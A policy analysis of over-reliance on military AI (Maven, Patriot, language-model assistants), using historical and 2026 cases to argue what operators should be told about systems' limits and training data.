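# Telling military operators what their AI systems cannot do and what data they learned from

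## What is over-reliance on military AI, and how is disclosure meant to reduce it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in imagery, merge reports from many sensors, suggest targets and summarise intelligence. Some air-defence systems can also fire by themselves. In most of these uses, a person makes the final decision or can halt the machine, and military policy relies on that person to catch mistakes. Over-reliance occurs when people trust a system more than its performance justifies and so stop catching its mistakes. One proposed remedy is disclosure, which means telling users where the system fails and how good its training data was.

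### The systems in use

The simplest kind of system is the object detector, which finds and labels things in pictures. One example comes from Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its computer-vision models scan live drone and satellite video, and a yellow box appears on the analyst's screen around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

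Data-fusion and targeting software uses the output of such detectors. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts detections, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. A user can select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American military operations) now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

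Language-model assistants write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary prose. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers such tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). A senior defence official said the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

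Weapons with autonomous functions can act as well as advise. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar. In semi-automatic mode, it ranks the threats and a soldier decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless a soldier stops it, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

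Object detectors, targeting software and language-model assistants are decision-support systems, which advise a human who makes the decision. The Patriot missile system works in much the same way in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, by contrast, the machine's decision stands unless the operator acts to override it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the system marks a grain lorry as a missile launcher and an analyst reports it as one. In an omission error, the operator misses something because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an unmarked launcher.

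Algorithm aversion, the reverse problem, is rejecting a system's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes one likely cause of aversion, which is that people expect a machine to be flawless and so underrate one that is good but imperfect.

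A military wants its operators to have calibrated reliance, which means following a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a grid to sort the choices that West Point cadets and civilians made in an aircraft-identification task.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
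|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission error) | Correct rejection |

Omission errors fit the grid only if the system's silence counts as advice that nothing is there. The cadets could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion, so the experiment could not measure omissions. This gap probably extends well beyond one experiment, because a launcher that no one notices does not get logged.

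A single case of following wrong advice is also weak evidence of bias. Kahn and her co-authors counted only the rounds in which participants could have checked the picture against a guide. But if a system is right 95 times in 100 and the operator cannot check it, following it is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. Whether reliance counts as automation bias depends on how much reliance the system's performance warrants. The simplest argument for disclosure is that operators have little basis for judging this if nobody has told them how well the system performs.

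Following a good system more often is not the same as calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* separates the two, noting that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well while merely complying. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, participants received advice through four different interfaces, and the advice was right on 75% of trials. Between the sparsest interface and the richest, the share of all trials on which they followed right advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%, but the share on which they followed wrong advice also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1%. With the richest interface, participants followed more advice overall but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

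### Why a more accurate system can make the bias worse

Improving the system does not remove over-reliance and can make it worse. An operator who checks a hundred recommendations and finds ninety-nine correct learns that checking is mostly wasted effort. When the workload is heavy, the operator attends to tasks that seem to need it more. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe how higher accuracy strengthens trust, which leads people to scrutinise the system less. Mental overload and outputs that are laborious to verify make the problem worse.

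Better accuracy can increase automation bias, but it does not always do so. An earlier review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people using a constantly accurate system made more automation-bias errors than people using one that varied between high and low accuracy. That comparison does not separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of consistency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites work in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the job by hand. By contrast, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which participants rejected wrong advice equally often whether the system's reliability was high or low.

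In a hypothetical example, a detector makes 1,000 calls and gets 80% of them right. Its operators know it is unreliable and catch 60% of the 200 errors, so 80 get through. An upgrade then raises accuracy to 90%. If the operators relax and catch only 10% of the 100 errors, 90 get through, more than before the upgrade. At 95% accuracy, only 50 errors would get through even if operators caught none. A large enough gain in accuracy therefore outweighs the effect of over-reliance. But operators would then catch few if any of the remaining errors, which may well cluster in the conditions where the system is weakest.

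### Functional limits and two kinds of data

A functional limit is a condition, task or input for which a system performs poorly or has not been tested. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testing has shown that it performs as stated. The system may give no warning when it is used outside that envelope. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable medical model can give a confident wrong answer when an input differs from its training data, and a busy clinician does not question it. A vehicle detector trained on desert imagery could make similarly confident errors over snow.

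Knowing where a system fails is more useful to an operator than knowing its average accuracy. Suppose a detector makes 100 calls and gets 90 right, and 8 of its 10 errors are among the 20 calls it made over snow. An operator told only that the detector is 90% accurate must check all 100 calls or guess which to check. If the operator is told that it is unreliable over snow, they can check those 20 calls, find most of the errors, and trust the other 80, of which 78 are right. In terms of the grid, this warning moves cases from automation bias to correct rejection without pushing others into algorithm aversion. A vague warning could easily cause both shifts. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws the same principle from older research on trust in automation, which is that people rely on a system appropriately when they understand its capabilities and limits, and that raising their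 trust is no substitute for this understanding.

Many functional limits come from the training data, the examples from which a model learned. Maven's training data included at least 4 million hand-labelled images of military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Training data is different from input data, which is the imagery, reports and databases that a fielded system works on during operations. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports, and the number has grown since.

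People often use "bad data" to mean both gaps in training data and problems with input data, and a disclosure that does not separate them will warn of the wrong thing. A gap in the training data exists at delivery and is the same for every unit that receives that version of the model. The supplier (the company or laboratory that builds the system) is best placed to describe it, and can do so once per version. Input data changes by the hour and largely belongs to the military. An operator cannot learn from a document written at delivery that an entry in a target database has since gone out of date, but might learn it from a date beside the entry.

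Outdated data that people had fed into the system likely caused the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Even a perfect description of the training images would not have warned operators about this fault in the input data. Likewise, current imagery does not help a detector that was never trained to recognize the vehicle it shows.

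A language model's answer may rest on a report that the user uploaded, on web text the model learned from, or on neither, and the prose reads the same in each case. In 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Public accounts do not establish how the analyst used the tool, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of disclosure, if any, would have helped.

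### From a known limit to a changed decision

Disclosure can go to several audiences with different needs. Testers want raw results to judge whether the system is fit to field. Legal advisers have to decide whether a planned use would comply with the law of war. Legislatures want enough information to question a budget or an accident. The public wants an account of what its armed forces are doing, although an enemy can read anything the public can. Operators and commanders act on the system's advice. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, singles them out by calling for training for personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends training technical staff as well.

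Operators and commanders are the main concern from here on, because they are the people who can over-rely on AI. An operator decides whether to believe a particular yellow box, while a commander decides whether to use the detector over this terrain at all and how much checking to require. Because commanders make these decisions, CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* describes both what these systems can do and what precautions commanders should take.

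For disclosure to change what either of them does, five things must happen:

1. Someone knows the limit.
2. That knowledge reaches the operator.
3. The operator understands it.
4. The operator recalls it under pressure.
5. The operator has the time and the authority to act on it.

The chain fails if any link breaks. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time.

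An AI system's limits are hard to identify. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way in which a general-purpose model, such as a language model, will fail, and good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. A detector with one narrow task should be easier to test, although an enemy who changes camouflage can still take it outside the conditions in which it works reliably.

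Operators may never learn what a developer knows about its system. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what data they trained on and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed, partly for commercial reasons. Even when a supplier is willing to share the information, it has to pass through a procurement office and a training school to reach the operator. Operators may still ignore it. In a civilian example that Kahn and colleagues recount in the CSET brief, Tesla sent out new driver-assistance software after a 2023 recall with a written summary that drivers were free to ignore.

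A warning that reaches operators may still mislead them. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced users who know little about AI.

An operator may have passed an exam on the system's limits in a quiet classroom months before using it in an operation. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure among the things that make decisions with AI less reliable, especially on short timelines. Under those conditions, operators are also most likely to forget a limit they only half remember.

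Time is also scarce because militaries buy these systems largely for speed. The Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people share such work, so that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. But critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

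The organisation decides how authority is divided between operators and the system. US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, and critics of the crews' training said it favoured rote drills over judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the people who wrote the procedures. An operator following such procedures could know the system's limits and still be under orders to ignore them.

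## What did operators know when military automation misled them?

Known limits of military systems have failed to change operators' decisions for different reasons in different accidents. Between 1988 and 2003, American air-defence crews using software that followed fixed rules shot down an airliner and two friendly jets, and failed to stop a missile. Investigators have studied those cases at length. Two more cases date from 2026, when US forces were using modern AI, and most public information about them comes from anonymous officials.

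### Dhahran, 1991

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of the American service members who died in the war. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept the missile. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which Raytheon had designed. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles.

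Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, according to Ding (2024) in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents. They gave the patch low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without rebooting it.

A 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Patriot project office had warned users four days before the attack that "very long run times" could throw off the tracking. The office did not specify how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and about 20 would have been enough for it to lose track of a Scud.

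Better disclosure would more plausibly have changed the outcome in this case than in any of the others. The crew lacked only one number, which was how long the system could run before it needed a restart, and a short instruction could have given it to them. A restart was quick and needed nobody's permission, though it would not have guaranteed an interception.

Ding blames a gap between developers and users. The Pentagon has usually bought software on the waterfall model, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system, and operators comment only near the end. By then, changes are slow and expensive. As a result, displays are awkward, engineers miss hazards because they don't know how crews will use the system, and some hazards that testers find are never fixed. The same gap damages disclosure. At Dhahran, the specialists understood the fault but were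 wrong about how crews used the system, so they misjudged how much the fault mattered.

Ding would rather involve operators from the start than warn them at the end. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force's own software team kept in touch with users of its flight-planning tool and made several fixes within 12 hours when the tool went down. This was a single mission, as Ding acknowledges, and a crashed planning tool is much easier to notice than a slowly drifting clock. Still, on this argument, disclosure is a substitute for repair, useful for limits that nobody has fixed yet.

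### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later, Patriot units in the Iraq War shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About a week later, another battery destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Between those two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Ding counts all three as friendly-fire incidents among the war's 12 Patriot engagements.

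The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the US Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training, according to the military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes.

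Patriot's wider trouble in telling friend from foe was well known. It had come up in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot units because the radars locked on to them so often. Ding says that operators also knew of most of these shortcomings. So the crews probably had a general sense that identification was unreliable, without having practised for the specific error they faced.

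The Army had taught Patriot crews the opposite. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the shootdowns. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army was very pleased with the results, and it went on to cut both the experience level of its crews and their training.

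In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble and argued the case with the people who designed the system and its training, without success. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the source for this and has an obvious stake in it, but the task force independently reached a similar view. It found that the crews relied too much on the machine, and it called for more operator control.

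Hawley judges that in both shootdowns the crews "did what they had been trained to do", encouraged by their commanders and by a widespread and mostly mistaken belief in the system's reliability. This is worse than a missing warning, because the crews had received the wrong message about reliability.

A crew that had rehearsed this error would have had a reason to query the Tornado's classification before firing. But Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much, since they had so little time and information to override the system. The crew also believed a missile was coming at them, and holding fire on a real one could have killed them. Disclosure would probably have been more useful to commanders, who could have changed the rules for self-defence shots before the war.

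The F-18 shootdown partly tests that idea, because commanders knew by then that the system could mislead them. After the Tornado, they ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and locked onto the F-18.

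Two separate limits were involved. The first was that Patriot radars operating close together produced false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. Ding thinks this would have been hard to uncover during development, and nobody can warn operators about a limit that hasn't been found. The second was the link between "ready" and "fire", a basic fact about how automatic mode worked. Hawley says the director either did not know it or forgot it in the heat of the moment. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement, which Hawley considers hindsight.

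The Army later did much of what an advocate of disclosure would ask for. It accepted that the system is not always right, added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and taught crews how to question a classification, but it did not make the training much longer. Meanwhile, the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots and still held it in 2017, so the later record can't show how much the better-informed crews contributed. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

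### The Vincennes, 1988

The shootdown of Iran Air flight 655, which killed all 290 people on board, is usually cited as the opposite case, in which the machine was right and the crew overrode it. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

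But they may have misread the system's data rather than rejected it. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

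Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction offers a second explanation. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, while the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received an accurate report of the Navy aircraft's descent and could have taken it to be the airliner's. According to another account, the crew mistook falling range for falling altitude.

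If any of these accounts is right, "algorithm aversion" describes the case only loosely. A general warning that Aegis makes mistakes could have done harm, because the crew should have trusted the altitude figures more than it did. The crew needed to know that the altitude was reliable, that the display did not show climb or descent, and that track numbers could change without warning. They probably would not have remembered all this, because they were expecting an attack and decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. An arrow on the screen showing climb or descent would have worked better than any briefing.

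The Navy's sea tests of Aegis also gave it little evidence of how crews would handle an ambiguous aircraft on a civilian air route. Auditors who had finished their interviews before the accident found that crews in the tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the threat.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that at least 157 people died, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

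The military has said little publicly about the incident. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that it "correlated" with an American attack, but by late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility. In July, a defence official said only that the investigation was continuing. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress said an outside officer had submitted a first version of the findings in April, and demanded its release. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 22 September, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

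The rest of the account comes from leaks, though several outlets have obtained similar ones. In March, The Washington Post (2026) and *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cited unnamed sources who said the preliminary findings pointed to an American strike based on old target data. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from those records without checking them against recent satellite images, which would have shown a school.

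Sources describe two warnings that failed in different ways. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times after the analyst's note but never updated its entry.

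Senior officers did receive the second warning, if CNN's sources are right. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts that three of those sources described messages to the officers saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. No official has confirmed this. It is also not publicly known whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

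AI's role is the least certain of all, and it remains unknown whether software proposed the school as a target. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model, to help choose targets. Some press reports cite US officials who blame over-reliance on AI, while the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

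Even if Palantir's denial is correct, an operator could still have been misled, because software can work as designed on a false record. In 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Operators should hear about such functional limits, but these figures don't show whether a database entry is seven years out of date.

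A date beside the entry, or an old image next to a new one, might have helped more. Semafor notes that reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But a date would have helped only if those who saw it acted on it, and the reported behaviour of the senior commanders suggests they might not have. Maven also supplied far more targets than earlier methods could. CSIS describes the 1,000 struck on the first day as a tenfold increase. If a large share of them had carried the same warning, resolving those warnings would have delayed much of the opening attack.

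CNN's sources said that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. The same sources said that by early July the military had not begun the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official countered that the independent investigation replaced that review.

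Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir eventually made dozens of changes to the software, Bloomberg reported on 22 September, according to the summary in The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

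This feature tells analysts about the input data as they use it, which fits the reported failure. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the bad entry stays there for the next person. Flagging doubtful targets also invites a new omission error, since an analyst may read the absence of a flag as proof that somebody has checked. Users therefore need to know how often the feature misses a school.

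### The Chinese ship, 2026

During the same war, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode on 18 September. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, four people told CNN that the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship after the report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command involved responded to CNN. The ship's actual cargo is unknown.

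According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

Disclosure could have helped both the analyst and the report's readers. The analyst needed to know that a chatbot can state an unsupported conclusion as fluently as a supported one. That weakness is widely known, and no public account describes the analyst's training, so a missing warning may not have been the problem. The readers were at a greater disadvantage because apparently nothing in the report's appearance showed that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, and a familiar format normally signals that trained people have weighed the evidence.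 One line stating which claims came from a model, and whether anyone had checked them against the sources, would have given readers a reason to examine those claims. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

Officials went back to the underlying intelligence before anyone boarded the ship, and they called off the operation. Unlike the Tornado's attackers, they had more than a minute to decide and evidence they could recheck.

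### Where the chain broke

| Case | Limit or fault | Who knew beforehand | Where the chain broke | Would better disclosure have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Tracking drifted with running time | Technical specialists | Understanding: the warning gave no number | Very plausibly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as anti-radiation missiles | Testers | Reaching operators: training left it out | Perhaps, though the crew had a minute |
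| F-18, 2003 | False missile tracks | Probably nobody | Knowing the limit | No |
| F-18, 2003 | A "ready" launcher fires in automatic mode | Anyone who knew the mode well | Understanding or recall | Perhaps, with practice |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Display did not show climb or descent | At least one engineer | Reaching operators | A better display would have done more |
| Minab, 2026 (reported) | Target record years out of date | An analyst, later senior officers | Reaching commanders, then acting | A date might have helped reviewers |
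| Chinese ship, 2026 (reported) | Chatbot's claim about the cargo was wrong | Nobody, until officials checked | Reaching readers: no sign of the chatbot's role | Plausibly, and sooner |

In most of these cases somebody knew of the limit, but people failed to pass that knowledge on or act on it. In the Tornado and Vincennes cases, engineers or testers knew something the crew could have used, and the organisation did not pass it on in time. Disclosure is best suited to fixing that kind of failure. Minab fits the chain less neatly because, on CNN's account, the commanders had both the knowledge and the authority to order another check, but preferred speed. Having the time and authority to act on a warning does not help if commanders decide it is not worth the delay.

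These cases do not show how often disclosure would help, because they are famous for having gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Nobody opens an inquiry when a crew remembers a warning and holds fire, or when a crew dismisses a warning and turns out to be right. Hindsight also makes the relevant warning look more conspicuous than it was. An investigator who knows about the school can find the 2019 note, but a commander in February might have faced hundreds of notes like it, most of them about buildings that had not changed. Measuring how much a warning changes decisions requires comparing people who received it with people who did not, and accidents do not provide that comparison.

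## What should operators be told about what a system cannot do?

Before the strike on Dhahran, the Patriot project office warned crews about a real fault but left out the number they needed to act on the warning. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is even less useful, because it applies to every system and calls for no particular action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines military systems type by type and argues that criticisms of one often do not apply to another. A statement of limits therefore has to describe one system, and it should include only limits that could change what an operator or commander does.

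Seven items meet that test. The examples below are for an imaginary detector that finds vehicles in drone video.

| Item | Example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Testers tried it by day, over desert and farmland, below 3,000 metres | Whether to use it on this mission |
| Performance by condition | It finds 9 in 10 lorries over sand and 3 in 10 over snow | How much to check, and whether to send another sensor |
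| Kinds of error and their direction | It mistakes buses for launchers more often than it misses launchers | Whether to check the alarms or search the unmarked picture |
| Behaviour outside the envelope | It gives an unfamiliar vehicle the nearest name it has, without a warning | Whether a normal-looking answer means anything |
| Ways an enemy can fool it | Netting and decoys | When to ask for a second source |
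| Meaning of confidence scores | Of the calls it scored above 90%, 80% were right | Which calls to review first |
| Changes in this version | Better over snow, worse on boats | Whether earlier experience still applies |

### Where the system works, and how well

A commander needs to know a system's operating envelope to decide whether to use it at all. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers test systems under different operational conditions and tell users where the systems perform well and where they perform poorly.

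Project Maven has been used more than once outside the conditions it was built for. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine. The detectors struggled with snow and could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Scores recovered after the Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models.

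In the best-known figures by condition, reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and summarised by Nordot, Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks fell from about 60% to 30% in snow. These figures are now dated, and no newer breakdown by condition appears to be public. More recent evidence is vaguer. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at recognising ships was still not where anyone would want it, despite an enormous effort to collect images. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reported no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

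Even the old snow figure has changed as it has been retold. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes a drop below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Yet *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, notes that Maven's training data was mostly desert. Commanders in Iraq and Norway would draw opposite conclusions from these two versions, so the figure has to be reported together with the condition it applies to.

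A more controlled demonstration uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in such images. It named 96.8% correctly in the places where it had trained and 22.8% in new places, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

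This is partly because the network had learned the places as well as the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network on the surroundings alone, it still scored 75.6% in familiar places, but only 6.9% in new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in new places, which is still poor but better than a network given the whole image.

The viewing angle mattered almost as much. When the radar looked down at an angle the network had trained on, accuracy was between 83% and 89%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A mission planner who knew this could choose a flight path that keeps the radar close to an angle used in training. Shaya recommends reporting this angle gap beside any accuracy figure, along with the scores for background alone and vehicle alone. Operators can use the angle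 gap, but the other two scores are mainly for testers.

These results come from research networks and public images, so they do not directly measure how a fielded military radar would perform. But other networks share the weakness. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, tested many networks and reported no good method for handling changes of scene and angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists other conditions that alter a target's radar image, including the target's configuration and material and the sensor's resolution. A video detector would need a different list, with light and weather near the top.

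Nobody can test a system in every combination of conditions. Just five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three ranges and ten types of target make 600 combinations. Testers may have only a few images for some of them, and a detector that gets 9 of 10 test images right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Operators should therefore be told the number of trials behind each accuracy figure.

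If nobody has tested a system in a given condition, the statement should say "not tested", which does not mean "poor". Most camera systems for spotting drones were developed and tested in clear weather, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). If the statement includes this gap, a commander who expects fog can order a quick trial. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, wants militaries to separate the gaps they know about from those nobody has thought of. Disclosure can cover only the known gaps.

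Operators also need to know how well people do under the same conditions. A detector that finds 30% of tanks in snow may still be worth following if tired analysts find 20%. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The comparison also has to account for speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike. Maven needed less than a second on the same video.

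### What kind of mistake, and how often an alarm is true

Calling a detector "60% accurate" could mean that it finds 60% of the tanks present, or that 60% of the objects it labels as tanks are tanks. The operator has to search the unmarked parts of the picture if the detector misses tanks, and check the objects it labeled if it raises false alarms.

Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose a detector with that error rate searches 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks and finds 30 of them. It would also make 1,000 false detections, so although it found 60% of the tanks, only about 3% of its detections would be correct.

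False alarms also far outnumber true ones when real targets are rare. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged 9 ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). If an identification aid had treated each sortie as one track, detected every missile and misidentified one friendly track in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 9 true alarms and about 41 false ones. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of Patriot.

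Over the month, the aid would raise 9 true alarms and about 41 false ones. The share of a system's alarms that are true is its positive predictive value, which here is 9 ÷ 50, or 18%. In general:

Positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

| Assumed rate of misreading friendly tracks | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
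| 1 in 100 | 9 | 410 | 2% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 69% | 99.99% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | None | 99.98% |

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. An aid that called every track friendly would miss all nine missiles and still be 99.98% accurate. The aid that catches every missile but misreads one friendly track in 1,000 would score lower, at about 99.9%.

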